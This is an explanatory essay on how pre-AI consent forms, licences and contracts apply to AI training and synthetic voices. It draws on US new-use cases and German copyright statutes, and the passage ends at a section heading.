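# How consent given before generative AI should be read when it is applied to AI uses

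## What it means for a permission to outlast the technology it was written for

For decades, actors, authors, musicians and patients have signed documents that let others use their voices, works or personal data. They signed many of these documents before anyone could build generative AI, meaning computer models that train on existing examples to produce new text, images, music or speech. Companies and institutions that hold the old material now want to use it in such models. Whether they may do so depends largely on the scope of the consent they obtained, meaning the acts it permits. A new use is one that became possible, or commercially real, only after the document was signed.

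In an invented example, a voice actor records 20 hours of narration for a production company in 2012 and accepts a flat fee. Her contract lets the company "record, edit, reproduce and distribute the Recordings in all media now known or hereafter devised". The last six words are a future-technology clause, common wording that extends a grant to media not yet invented. In 2026 the company wants to train a speech model on the recordings and sell a synthetic voice that sounds like hers. It believes it already has her permission for both.

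*PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) studies the risks voice actors face. One narrator in the study discovered only after recording an audiobook that an exhibit to the contract allowed the narrator's voice to be replicated. Others had contracts that didn't mention AI at all. Practical Law's *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry* (2024), a practice note for lawyers, observes that many organisations have accumulated licensed content that may be suitable for training AI, and advises checking the scope of the old licences before using it.

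### What consent does

Consent makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong the person consenting. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses the case of a traveller who asks to borrow a car to reach the airport. By agreeing, the owner releases the traveller from a duty not to take it. Taking the car may still be wrong overall, for instance if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car. So even if the actor did consent to a synthetic voice in 2012, that removes one complaint against the company, but others may remain. Renzo also points out that consent serves the person who receives it, who needs to know which duties remain in order to avoid doing wrong. The production company has such an interest because it paid for the permission and may have planned around it.

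A permission leaves the underlying right in place and makes a limited exception to it. In *The Scope of Consent*, Manson gives the example of a woman who lets one person into her home. She has not let in anyone else or agreed to a kiss. But the exception always covers acts whose details the person giving permission does not know. Someone who lends a camera has no idea what pictures the borrower will take, and the borrower need not ask before taking each one. Manson calls this "open-but-bounded". On any sensible reading, then, the company may distribute the narration in a file format that did not exist in 2012, and the dispute is over where the boundary lies.

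### When a use needs permission at all

This matters only if the act requires permission, which it does only if it would infringe a right or break a promise. For example, the company may listen to the narration and count the pauses without asking anyone.

Creative Commons is a nonprofit that publishes standard copyright licences for sharing works freely. According to its *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023), a developer does not need to rely on the licence if an exception to copyright covers the training. In the United States, that exception might be fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's consent. A developer who follows the licence has permission only under copyright, so privacy law may still forbid the training. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* concludes that a stricter licence may hinder human readers without stopping AI use, since many AI uses may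 fall outside copyright.

A single project can therefore need more than one permission. Copying the actor's files involves the copyright in the recordings, while selling her voice involves whatever separate rights she has in it. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act allows people to imitate the sounds in a recording, so a copyright owner cannot object to a soundalike merely because it imitates the recording. But the law firm Venable (2024) reported that the U.S. Copyright Office, which administers federal copyright law, concluded that the section does not displace state laws against unauthorised digital replicas. A digital replica is a computer-made version of a real person's voice or likeness that performs what the person did not.

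A promise can restrict a use that no such right would forbid. If the company had promised in 2012 to use the recordings only for one series of audiobooks, training on them would break that promise, even if copyright law allowed the copying.

### Release, licence, assignment and data-protection consent

A release is a signed statement by which a person permits the use of their image, voice or performance. It covers rights that protect the person, which in the United States are mainly state rights of privacy and of publicity (the right to control the commercial use of one's identity). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) lists these state rights and four federal statutes, including the Copyright Act, as the main existing law on replicas. A licence is permission from a rights holder to use a work or dataset in stated ways, without transfer of ownership.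 The 2012 clause combines, in one sentence, a release for the actor's performance and a licence of whatever copyright she holds in the result.

An assignment goes further and transfers the right itself. Kim's *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright* notes that copyright law lets owners do this by agreement. If the actor had assigned her copyright in 2012, the company would own it and would need nobody's permission under copyright law to copy the files for training. What she and the company imagined then about the future would hardly matter. The assignment would not transfer her rights in her voice, because an assignment transfers only the right it names. For those rights, the Copyright Office recommended a new federal law that would let people license their digital replicas, with safeguards, but not assign the right outright, so the person would remain the owner however broad the licence.

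Consent under European data-protection law has its own conditions, which *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) sets out. The person must take a clear affirmative step, and the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. An organisation with several purposes needs consent for each. The person may withdraw consent at any time, whereas someone who sells a licence ordinarily cannot withdraw it. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data in Europe, so an organisation without it may still be acting lawfully. A recording of an identifiable speaker is personal data as well as a performance, so a company could hold a valid licence to it and still lack any legal ground to process it.

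### What training and synthesis do with the recordings

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, using copies of existing material. The company would first copy the 20 hours of recordings, cut them into clips and pair each clip with its text. Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026) kept only clips between 0.3 and 30 seconds long for the recent text-to-speech system described in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*. Software converts each clip into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The model predicts the sound from the text and the sound so far. The software measures how far the prediction is from the real clip and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the parameters reflect general patterns in how people speak written words.

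This process creates copies at several points. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) lists downloads, conversions between formats, transfers to fast storage and temporary copies made while the model processes each batch. The finished parameters may also contain a copy if the model has memorised an example well enough to reproduce it. AI companies describe this as rare and unintended, while rights holders point to many instances of near-identical output.

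Twenty hours is very little material by current standards. The speech systems that Guan and colleagues compare were trained on between 50,000 and 5 million hours, so the actor's narration would make up at most 1/2,500 of such a training set.

Synthesis is the use of a trained model to produce new material. To imitate a particular person's voice, the user gives the model a text and a short sample of that voice. A component called a speaker encoder can turn the sample into a list of numbers that represents the voice, and the model generates matching speech without any change to its parameters. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) puts the necessary sample at 3 to 10 seconds. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* that 3 seconds are enough for their model.

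The company could therefore do either without the other. It could train on all 20 hours and sell only voices that resemble nobody in particular, since the system that Hu and colleagues built can also create new voices from a written description. Or it could sell the actor's voice by downloading that system, which is available under an open licence, and giving it three seconds of her narration. Those three seconds are one part in 24,000 of what the company has on file, and the model need not have trained on any of her recordings. A permission that deals only with training would not address this second plan at all.

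The two can also overlap. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a narrow set of examples, such as one speaker's recordings. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one person's speech in one language, and it then produced that voice in ten. The purpose of this training is to replicate the voice. The Copyright Office warns that training is "rarely a single event", and that different people may continue it later with different data and aims. Whether the 2012 contract lets the company train on the recordings is therefore too broad a question.

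### Meaning, gap and validity

Arguments about old permissions tend to treat three separate questions as one: what the words meant, how to fill a gap the parties never considered, and whether the consent binds at all.

The meaning of "reproduce" fits the copying that training requires, and nothing in the clause restricts the purpose of a copy. The actor can answer that the clause covers reproduction "in all media", and that a medium carries the Recordings to a listener. A set of parameters does not do that unless it has memorised them. The synthetic voice is harder for the company to justify. The company would be selling sentences that the actor never spoke, which are not "the Recordings", and the future-technology clause extends the permission to new media but not to new content. The company's best argument probably rests on the word "edit", but applying it to newly generated sentences stretches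 its meaning.

People leave most of the terms of a permission unspoken and rely on shared background. Manson compares a shopper who asks for five red apples and does not need to add that she would rather not have them thrown at her. Anyone who wants something out of the ordinary ought to mention it. Unfortunately both sides can use this principle. The actor may argue that narrators in 2012 sold narration, and that a company wanting the power to make her voice utter new sentences should have asked for it. The company may reply that it did ask for something unusually wide, and that she could have insisted on a reservation clause, which keeps for the grantor every right not expressly granted. (Philosophers also disagree about whether private intentions or outward words fix the scope of consent.)

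Perhaps neither side thought about speech models in 2012. If so, there is no decision to find in their intentions, and a default rule, which applies when the contract is silent, has to settle the question. The rule might leave new uses with the actor, give them to the company, or let the company proceed if it pays her more. The merits of each option have little to do with what either side meant. If the actor keeps new uses, the company must find and pay every narrator in its archive, including some who have died or disappeared. If the company gets them, a flat fee from 2012 buys a product that may compete with the actor for work. The company may deny that there is a gap, arguing that "hereafter devised" put the risk of unknown uses on the actor and that she took the fee on those terms. Interpreting a contract is hardest to distinguish from filling a gap in it when general words about the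 future are applied to something nobody foresaw.

Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, distinguishes the conditions under which consent is valid, meaning that it creates a permission, from whatever determines which acts it permits. In Manson's example, a man signs a "consent form" for his motorbike under threat of death. The form's content is clear, but it permits nothing because he signed under threat.

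Less dramatic defects are harder to judge, partly because standards differ between fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a substantial medical intervention is generally impermissible unless a competent adult has agreed to it voluntarily and with sufficient information. Contract law requires much less. Kim reports that courts have held that properly presented terms of service can bind consumers who regularly fail to read them. The actor's signature could easily meet the contract standard but not the medical one.

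Pistilli and Trevelin think generative AI defeats informed consent altogether. A voice actor may permit a text-to-speech system for audiobooks, and the same model could then produce hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice in that voice. No one can foresee all the outputs. This proves less than they suggest, since someone who lends a camera cannot foresee all the photographs either. Manson defends broad consent, which is consent to a range of future research not specified at the time, on this basis. Donors to a biobank, a store of human tissue samples, can permit research they know nothing about without also permitting the sale of their data or its use by the police. They need to understand the kind of act they are permitting. Pistilli and Trevelin's example is better evidence that consent to audiobooks covers only audiobooks. Still, an actor who read "media hereafter devised"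 in 2012 may not have been able to understand that it might include a machine speaking as her. Manson also leaves open whether broad consent meets the stricter medical standard, which requires specific information about specific acts.

The remedies for the two plans also differ. If the actor proves that she never gave valid permission for the synthetic voice, the company can stop selling it and delete the sample. A trained model is harder to correct. Pistilli and Trevelin note that a person's data keeps influencing the model's parameters after she withdraws consent, and that removing this influence requires retraining the model, which is very expensive and may not remove it completely.

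The actor's statement that she "never imagined this" can support an argument about what the contract means, whether it has a gap, or whether it is valid, with very different consequences. If the argument about meaning succeeds, the clause does not cover the synthetic voice, and the rest of the contract stands. If the contract has a gap, the actor may win or lose, depending on the default rule. A successful challenge to validity could invalidate the whole grant, including the right to distribute the narration, which she was glad to sell and does not want back.

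## How American courts read old licences: film, television, video and e-books

American courts have heard arguments like the actor's since the early days of film. In what lawyers call new-use disputes, a licence holder exploits the work through a technology that appeared after the licence was granted, without asking again. The leading cases concern television, videocassettes and e-books rather than AI, but the judges had to read clauses much like the one in the 2012 contract, and they disagreed about how to read them.

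### *Maytime* on television

In January 1930 the owners of a German musical play, known in America as *Maytime*, assigned its film rights to Hans Bartsch, who assigned them to Warner Brothers that May. MGM took over the rights in 1935, made a successful film, and began licensing it to television in 1958. Bartsch's widow sued, arguing that the 1930 assignments did not include television rights, so the authors had kept those rights until they transferred their copyright to her husband later in the decade.

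The grant let the film company project the play "by the art of cinematography or any process analogous thereto". The trial judge thought television was an analogous process. On appeal, Judge Henry Friendly (1968), in *Bartsch v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, Inc*, rejected that reading, partly because it would also have let the company broadcast a live performance of the play, a right nobody thought it had bought. He ruled for MGM because other words in the grant gave the company a worldwide right to "license and exhibit" films made from the play. He reasoned that exhibiting a film means showing it by any method, including television.

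Friendly did not think anyone could discover what the parties had intended, because Bartsch was dead, the original owners apparently were too, and Warner Brothers' lawyer could not remember the negotiation. Friendly also saw little use in trying to "distill decisive meaning out of language that very likely had none". He chose between two approaches from a treatise by the copyright scholar Melville Nimmer. Under the narrow approach, a licence covers only the unambiguous core of the medium it names, so "motion picture rights" means showing film in cinemas. Under the broad approach, which both Nimmer and Friendly preferred, the licence holder may pursue any use that reasonably falls within the medium described. If the words are broad enough to cover the new use, a grantor who wants to exclude it must negotiate an exception.

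Two facts made this easier to accept. First, some people already knew of television in 1930. A lawyer for the Bartsch side recalls, in FindLaw's *Second Circuit Reversal Regarding Disney's Fantasia On Videocassettes*, testimony that engineers had demonstrated it publicly in New York as early as 1927. Friendly set aside an earlier New York case in which the new medium had been completely unknown when the parties signed. Second, Bartsch was an experienced businessman. Friendly contrasted him with Ettore, a prize fighter who had granted film rights in a 1935 contract. Another federal court had refused to extend that contract to television, relying heavily on Ettore's lack of sophistication.

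### Two films on videocassette

In May 1969 Herbert Cohen licensed his song "Merry-Go-Round" for the film *Medium Cool*. The licence allowed the producers to record the song with the film "in any manner, medium, form or language", to make copies, and to show the film in cinemas and "by means of television". Cohen reserved all other rights. Paramount, which took over the licence, later sold about 2,725 videocassettes of the film for roughly $69,000.

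In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp*, Judge Hug (1988), writing for the federal appeals court for California and other western states (the Ninth Circuit), held that the licence did not cover the cassettes. Copyright law treats copying a work and distributing the copies to the public as separate rights, and he found that Cohen had granted only the first. Paramount replied that people watch cassettes on television sets, so selling them was a form of exhibition by television. Hug thought this stretched the words too far, because a broadcaster controls what viewers can see and when, whereas someone with a cassette can watch, skip and replay it at will.

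Both sides agreed that home video recorders were unknown in 1969. Hug concluded that the original producers could not have bargained or paid for video rights, and that Paramount should not collect the whole windfall. He read the reservation clause as excluding any use the parties had not known about. He also thought courts should read a licence in the light of federal copyright law, which he took to be meant to give authors valuable rights. Friendly had instead begun by holding that New York's ordinary contract law governed the *Maytime* dispute.

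Ten years later the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York on which Friendly had sat, heard a case about the home video release of Disney's *Fantasia*. In January 1939 Igor Stravinsky had accepted $6,000 to let Disney use *The Rite of Spring* in the film. The contract let Disney record the music "in any manner, medium or form" and use it in one motion picture. It had a reservation clause but no future-technology clause. Disney released *Fantasia* on videocassette and laser disc in 1991 and took in more than $360 million. Stravinsky's successor, the publisher Boosey & Hawkes, sued over sales in at least 18 foreign countries, since the music had no copyright protection in the United States.

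Judge Pierre Leval (1998) followed Friendly in *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. the Walt Disney Company*. He reasoned that a film on a cassette is still a motion picture, so the licence's words covered it, and Stravinsky needed to exclude such uses if he wanted to keep them. The lack of a future-technology clause made no difference, because Disney did not have to repeat what the licence already covered. The reservation clause made no difference either, because it stated what Leval, borrowing a remark of Friendly's, called a truism, that a grantor keeps whatever he has not granted. Disney also had unrefuted evidence that a small market for watching feature films at home existed by 1939, so Leval left open whether a new use must be foreseeable.

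Disney won the argument about the basic grant, but it did not win the case. The contract also made its right to record conditional on performance in theatres with licences from ASCAP, an American society that collects fees for composers. The trial judge had read this condition as forbidding direct sales to consumers, and had ruled for Boosey. Leval found the condition unclear, so he vacated that ruling and sent the question to trial. He also revived the publisher's contract and foreign copyright claims, which the trial judge had dismissed. The opinion therefore establishes that "motion picture" can include a cassette, but leaves open whether the ASCAP condition barred Disney from selling cassettes directly to consumers.

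Performers sued over the same cassettes. The executor of Leopold Stokowski, who had conducted the music, wanted a share of the video profits. According to FilM Suits' *Fantasia*, a page in an archive of film litigation, the court ruled for Disney on every claim except one about audio sales under a 1956 agreement.

It is debatable how deeply Hug and Leval disagreed. Cohen's licence named cinemas and television as the places where the producers could show the film, and Stravinsky's had no such list, so a careful reader might reach both results. But the judges clearly differed about method. Leval rejected Hug's preference for authors and said that courts should apply "neutral principles of contract interpretation". He denied that Friendly had adopted any default rule. In his view, a licensor or licensee who wants to depart from the more reasonable reading of the words has to negotiate for language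 that does so.

Leval treated Friendly's approach as a plain reading of the contract. Friendly himself thought the words probably had no decisive meaning on the point, and he chose the approach because it seemed fairer, which looks a lot like filling a gap. Leval's version could favour either side in principle, but in practice it helps whoever obtained broad wording, usually the licence holder.

### E-books

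Between 1961 and 1982 William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker granted publishers the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". In February 2001 a start-up called Rosetta Books began selling eight of their novels as e-books under new agreements with the authors. Random House, which held the old contracts, sued the next day and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the sales while the case continued.

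In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC*, Judge Sidney Stein refused in July 2001 to grant Random House a preliminary injunction against Rosetta's e-books. As a trial judge bound by the Second Circuit, he had to follow Leval's method, and applying it led him to a result that favoured the authors. The contracts had separate grants for book-club editions, reprints and Braille, which would have been unnecessary if "in book form" already covered every kind of book. The authors had also crossed out parts of the publishers' standard forms. He found that publishers generally understood "in book form" as a limited grant.

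Stein distinguished the *Maytime* and *Fantasia* cases on four grounds:

1. The film grants used much broader language.
2. Television and video were still ways of showing a motion picture, whereas he considered digital text a different medium from ink on paper. A reader can search an e-book, annotate it and change its type size, and needs software to read it at all.
3. The film companies had made a new work out of the licensed material and wanted to show that work. A book publisher mostly presents words that the author wrote.
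4. Friendly and Leval had worried that a narrow reading would discourage innovation by licence holders. In 2001, Stein thought, a start-up was at least as likely to innovate as an established publisher.

The second ground is the most open to dispute. A novel has the same sentences on a screen, and one could as easily say an e-book is a book in the way a cassette is a film. The first ground and the structure of the contracts probably support the decision without it. The decision was also provisional, since Stein only had to decide whether Random House was likely to win. The Second Circuit affirmed his refusal in 2002 without finally ruling on the merits.

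A court did reach a final ruling in a dispute over *Julie of the Wolves*, a children's novel by Jean George. Her 1971 contract gave Harper & Row, later HarperCollins, the exclusive right to publish the novel "in book form". In 2010 the digital publisher Open Road offered her a 50% royalty for an e-book. She preferred to stay with HarperCollins if it matched the offer, but it would pay only 25%, so she signed with Open Road. Open Road sold about 1,600 copies of the e-book in the first six months.

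HarperCollins sued, and in 2014 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled in its favour in *HarperCollins Publishers LLC v. Open Road Integrated Media, LLP*. She noted that George's contract lacked the word "print", which had pointed towards paper in the Rosetta contracts. But she relied mainly on paragraph 20, which barred HarperCollins from licensing certain uses without George's consent, including use by "computer, computer-stored, mechanical or other electronic means now known or hereafter invented". HarperCollins and George were to split the proceeds equally. Another paragraph gave the publisher the exclusive right to sell the rights listed in paragraph 20, so she concluded that George had granted electronic licensing to HarperCollins and kept a veto.

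George's literary agency wrote paragraph 20 in 1967 as standard wording for its authors and asked for it in her contract. The clause protected her by requiring her consent, but it became the main evidence that she had given the right away. Open Road pointed out that no commercial market for e-books existed in 1971. Buchwald replied that "hereafter invented" expressly covered future technology, and that people in publishing had already thought about delivering text by computer.

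As a result, neither HarperCollins nor George could license an e-book without the other's agreement. Buchwald recognised the risk of deadlock but thought it followed from what the parties had signed. She expected her ruling to have limited application, because newer contracts deal with e-books expressly. Loeb & Loeb's *HarperCollins Publishers LLC v. Open Road Integrated Media* (2014), a law firm's case note, reports that she later granted a permanent injunction against the Open Road edition. She refused HarperCollins's request for $1.1 million in legal fees, according to the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch.

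### What a future-technology clause extends

Even after the Open Road decision, a phrase like "hereafter invented" does not entitle a licence holder to every new technology, as an older New York case shows. In 1964 a company called Tele-Pac licensed 26 films to a distributor for "broadcasting by television or any other similar device", with the added words "now known or hereafter to be made known". The distributor later claimed that the licence also covered videocassettes.

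In *Tele-Pac, Inc. v. Grainger* (1991), Justice Sullivan, writing for the majority of a state appeals court, held that the licence did not cover videocassettes. He read its words about the future as applying to "device", and the device had to resemble television and be used for broadcasting. People speak of playing or showing a cassette, not broadcasting one. The distributor produced magazine and newspaper articles to show that home video recorders were already well known in 1964, which would have been good evidence under Friendly's reasoning. Sullivan gave it little weight because the grant was narrow by its own terms. Justice Asch, dissenting, quoted the sentence after the disputed one, which listed home television and other examples that were to "include, but not limit" the licence.

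Stein did the same with one of Vonnegut's contracts, which gave the publisher rights in "Xerox and other forms of copying, either now in use or hereafter developed". Random House argued that this clause supported its claim to e-books. Stein read it as covering only new kinds of photocopying, because the rights Vonnegut reserved elsewhere in the contract would have made no sense on any wider reading.

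Such a clause therefore widens only the noun it modifies, which in the actor's contract is "media". The effect can be large if the noun is broad. Buchwald cites *Reinhardt v. Wal-Mart*, a 2008 decision about a 1984 recording agreement. The agreement defined "records" as "all forms of reproduction", including those "now or hereafter known", and the court held that it covered digital uses invented later. Even Hug, who read Cohen's licence narrowly, distinguished it from contracts that allowed exhibition by any means "now or hereafter known".

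### Who should have to write the exception

Friendly's main argument was that Bartsch could have limited "exhibition" to a projector and a screen if he had wanted to. This is reasonable when the grantor knows that a new medium is coming. But Warner Brothers knew too, and the widow produced other contracts from 1930 that gave the studio television rights by name. Friendly answered that Warner may have preferred general words because asking Bartsch outright risked a refusal. That may well be true, but it is an odd reason to side with the studio, because it rewards a buyer for not mentioning what it wants.

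A better test is which party could more easily have dealt with the matter. A production company that uses one form for every narrator can add a sentence about speech synthesis once. Each narrator would have to think of the problem separately, pay for advice and risk losing the job. Styron had enough standing to strike out clauses, and George had an agency with its own standard wording. An ordinary voice actor is probably closer to the prize fighter, who also appeared on film and didn't deal in rights. New York courts generally read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. Buchwald also cited this rule against George, whose agent had supplied the clause. The rule would help the actor if the company wrote the 2012 contract and a judge found its wording ambiguous.

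In reply to this kind of sympathy, Leval admitted that shutting authors out of the profits from unforeseen uses was "not an altogether happy solution", but he thought it worse to deprive a buyer of rights that the contract reasonably included. He argued that holding people to their words encourages both sides to anticipate future uses and bargain for their full value, while special rules for authors would mostly enrich lawyers. This argument has some force for uses that people can imagine, but much less for uses that nobody has thought of, because neither side can put a price on them. Hug's windfall argument is strongest for these unimagined uses, though it doesn't establish that the author deserves the windfall either. A legislature can take the decision away from judges, as Germany and France have done for some unknown uses.

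Friendly also feared deadlock. If the film company could not show *Maytime* on television without the copyright owner's permission, and the owner could not license a television film without the company's, the public might not see it there at all. The broad approach avoids this by leaving one party in control. This argument is weak for the actor's voice, because she can make a new recording and license it to anybody. It is stronger for the training files, which only the company has. Even so, her 20 hours would be a tiny part of a modern training set, and the public would hardly notice their absence. Deadlock becomes a serious worry when a developer needs thousands of old permissions at once.

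On innovation, Leval warned that film producers would avoid new technology if using it meant losing the right to show films with licensed material in them. Stein's answer about start-ups carries over to AI fairly well. Speech developers can buy recordings from a company with an old archive or from actors directly, and either arrangement lets them build their product. What the courts' choice mainly changes is who receives the money. (Publishers' deals with AI companies raise the same issue.)

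### The 2012 contract under each approach

The actor's clause lets the company "record, edit, reproduce and distribute the Recordings in all media now known or hereafter devised". A judge taking the narrow approach would ask what she plainly granted. The future-technology clause expressly covers new ways of delivering the narration to listeners. But most people in 2012 would not have described copying the narration to adjust a model's parameters as reproducing an audiobook, and the doubt would count in her favour. She has no reservation clause like the one Hug relied on, but that should not defeat her claim, since Sullivan held that Tele-Pac did not need one when the grant itself was limited.

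Under the broad approach, the company can argue that "reproduce" covers its copies and that anyone who wanted to limit their purpose should have asked for that limit. The actor has legal grounds to contest this. Friendly accepted that a contract's context can limit a grant that looks unlimited, and Stein used context to read "copying" as only photocopying. In the actor's contract, the neighbouring verbs are "record", "edit" and "distribute", which all describe steps in bringing narration to an audience, so "reproduce" can be read the same way. Both readings are reasonable, but the company's is more literal, and Leval's method gives it a real chance of winning on training.

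If foreseeability matters, the outcome may depend on how broadly the court describes the new use. Leval required only evidence of home viewing in 1939, and did not ask whether anyone had imagined a videocassette. A judge who asks whether "computer speech" was well known in 2012 would find that it was, because car navigation devices already spoke in synthetic voices. But the same judge would probably say no if the question were whether a narrator could have expected a few seconds of her audiobook to supply an entire new voice. Who the grantor is also matters, because Friendly, in contrasting the businessman with the fighter, asked what the particular grantor had reason to know.

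The company's plan to sell a synthetic version of her voice is hard to defend under either approach. Friendly allowed MGM to put an existing film on television, but he thought it pretty clear that nobody had granted the right to televise a new live performance of the play. Newly generated speech is more like the live performance than the film. In 1969 Disney negotiated and paid for the right to issue *The Rite of Spring* from the *Fantasia* soundtrack on an album, and Leval considered that use clearly beyond the 1939 licence because it had no connection with the motion picture. If a broad film licence did not cover the same performance on a record, a licence of "the Recordings" should not cover sentences the actor never recorded.

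The 2012 clause includes the verb "edit", but it has nothing comparable to the express powers to alter and add to a work in the older film contracts. Stravinsky's contract let Disney adapt, change, add to or subtract from his music, and Disney cut the piece from 34 minutes to about 22.5 and reordered sections. The *Maytime* grant likewise allowed the film company to add to the play and use other dialogue. Film lawyers of the 1930s who wanted such powers wrote them into the contract.

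### Whether training is a medium

In all these cases, the new technology brought an existing work to an audience in a new way. Leval defined new-use disputes as being about "new marketing channels" for licensed works. Training is different because no listener hears the narration, and this is the actor's best argument. If a medium is a means of reaching an audience, then training is not a medium, and the words "now known or hereafter devised" do not help the company. Stein's third ground also supports the actor. The film companies had permission to create a new work before they claimed the right to show it in new ways, but the actor never gave permission to create a speech model.

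The company can reply that it does not need the future-technology clause for training because the licence already lets it "reproduce" the Recordings. Its most useful authority is Hug's decision, even though that is the decision that most favours authors. Hug held that Cohen's licence allowed copying in any manner, medium or form, and that Paramount went wrong only when it distributed the copies to the public. A company that copies narration for training and keeps the copies on its own servers has not distributed them. "Medium" can also refer to the thing that stores a work. Stein himself quoted a description of film, tape and disc as physical forms in which someone may fix a motion picture. In that sense a server's hard drive is a medium, and the company has reproduced the Recordings in one. Once it has permission for the copies, the remaining steps of training may not infringe copyright,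 since measuring a recording is not copying it.

The actor would answer that Cohen had allowed copies of one film with his song in it, and that nobody in that case used the copies to make something else. A right to copy for one purpose need not be a right to copy for every purpose. The dispute again depends on whether "reproduce" has an unstated limit, and the two approaches would probably favour different sides.

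The company's position also changes if its model has memorised part of the narration and can play it back. Selling the model would then distribute the Recordings, and the company could argue with some plausibility that a set of parameters is one of the media "hereafter devised". But it would have to say that the model contains her recordings, which is hard to reconcile with how AI companies usually describe memorisation.

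## German and French statutes on uses unknown at signing

American judges had to work out from each contract who controlled a new use, but Germany and France have statutes on the question. From 1966 until the end of 2007, German law made a grant of unknown uses void. Since then authors have been able to grant such uses, but they can withdraw the grant until shortly after the company gives notice of the new use, and they can claim separate payment. French law requires an express clause covering unknown uses and a share of the proceeds for the author.

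### The purpose rule and the old ban

German copyright law divides exploitation into "types of use" (*Nutzungsarten*), such as hardback, paperback and online publication. Courts generally require a new type to be technically and economically distinct from existing ones. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice held that the DVD was not a new type compared with the videocassette, mainly because it was replacing the cassette and had not opened a separate market.

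When a contract doesn't name the types of use it covers, section 31(5) of the German Copyright Act makes the extent of the grant depend on "the purpose envisaged by both parties to the contract" (English text provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice). Section 79 extends this rule to performers. The voice actor's 2012 clause lists verbs and "all media" but names no type of use, so a German judge would ask what she and the company wanted the recordings for. The answer is presumably selling narration to listeners. The company would have to show that the shared purpose included training, which it would not have to do under Leval's approach.

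The purpose rule helps less when a contract expressly grants every future use. The old section 31(4) voided such grants for any type of use still unknown at signing. The legal scholar Matthias Rudolph regards this ban as codifying earlier case law from the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court until 1945. In a 1933 case, the court reasoned that an agreed share of revenue protects an author from giving away copyright without sharing in the income from it.

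Germany's ban was simple, but it meant that a publisher with an archive of novels from the 1970s could not put them online without a new agreement with each author or heir. Parliament replaced the ban from 1 January 2008 through an amending act published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2007).

### Notice, revocation and later payment

Under section 31a, an author can now grant rights in unknown types of use if the contract is in writing, and can later revoke that part of the grant. The right to revoke ends three months after the publisher sends notice of a planned new use to the author's last known address, apparently even if the notice never arrives. The author cannot waive the right in advance, so a standard form cannot remove it. It ends early if the author dies, or if the two sides agree on payment after learning of the new use.

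An author who does not revoke can claim separate "equitable remuneration" under section 32c when the use begins. If the publisher has transferred the right to another company, such as an AI developer, that company owes the money instead of the publisher.

The German Copyright Act protects performers less than authors. Section 79b gives performers separate payment for a use they agreed to before it was known, but section 31a does not apply to them, so they have no right to revoke.

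Parliament also had to deal with contracts signed under the ban. Section 137l covers those made between 1 January 1966 and 1 January 2008 in which an author granted all essential rights, exclusively and without limits of time or place. It adds the unknown uses to the grant unless the author objects. In *Verträge über unbekannte Nutzungsarten nach dem Zweiten Korb*, a guide for librarians, Faelsch (2008) noted that this rule already affected old contracts, whereas section 31a would matter for future ones. An author who could not legally have granted unknown uses in 1995 could therefore lose them 13 years later by not objecting.

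### Contracts from 1995, 2012 and 2024

Suppose a German novelist has signed three publishing contracts, in 1995, 2012 and 2024, each for exclusive worldwide rights until the copyright expires. On 1 December 2026 the publisher posts her a notice that it will license all three novels for training a language model. Assume for now that training is a separate type of use, and that it was unknown until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

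The 1995 contract has the longest history:

- **1995:** The publisher receives only types of use known at the time.
- **1 January 2008:** Section 137l adds the types that were unknown in 1995, including those that are still unknown, subject to her objection.
- **End of 2008:** She can no longer object to types that had become known by the start of that year.
- **1 December 2026:** The publisher sends its notice about training.
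- **1 March 2027:** Her right to object to training ends.

The publisher can license the novel for training unless she objects in time. If she doesn't, she can claim separate payment only through a collecting society, an organisation that manages rights and distributes money for many authors.

If the publisher has a written clause covering unknown types of use for the 2012 novel, the novelist can revoke until 1 March 2027. After that, the publisher may go ahead and she can claim her payment directly. Without such a clause, the publisher needs a new agreement, and her failure to answer the letter does not count as one.

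The notice makes no difference to the 2024 novel. Training was a known use when she signed, so she has no right to revoke and no claim under section 32c. The publisher may license the novel for training if the contract names that use or if the purpose both sides envisaged included it. She still has the general right to equitable pay, but she was expected to address AI when negotiating the contract.

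If the novelist dies in January 2027, her right to revoke under the 2012 contract ends at once. Section 137l, which covers the older contracts, has no such provision, so her heirs may still be able to object for the 1995 novel.

The voice actor would be in a weaker position than the novelist if German law governed her 2012 contract. She cannot revoke, and section 79b probably does not help her, because it took effect only in March 2017 and older contracts generally remain under the earlier law. She can still rely on the purpose rule and on section 32a, which lets an author or performer demand a further share if the original pay proves disproportionately low compared with the earnings from the use, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. A flat fee followed by a profitable speech model looks like a good case for such a claim, although it would be hard to say how much her share of the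 training set earned.

The scheme is hard to apply to the synthetic voice, which is not obviously a use of her recorded performance. German law protects a person's voice mainly through a general right of personality, which has no similar timetable for notice and revocation.

A foreign company might also try to avoid the scheme by choosing another country's law in the contract. Section 32b makes the rules on equitable pay and further shares compulsory for significant uses in Germany, but it does not list section 31a or 32c.

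### Whether training is a type of use, and since when

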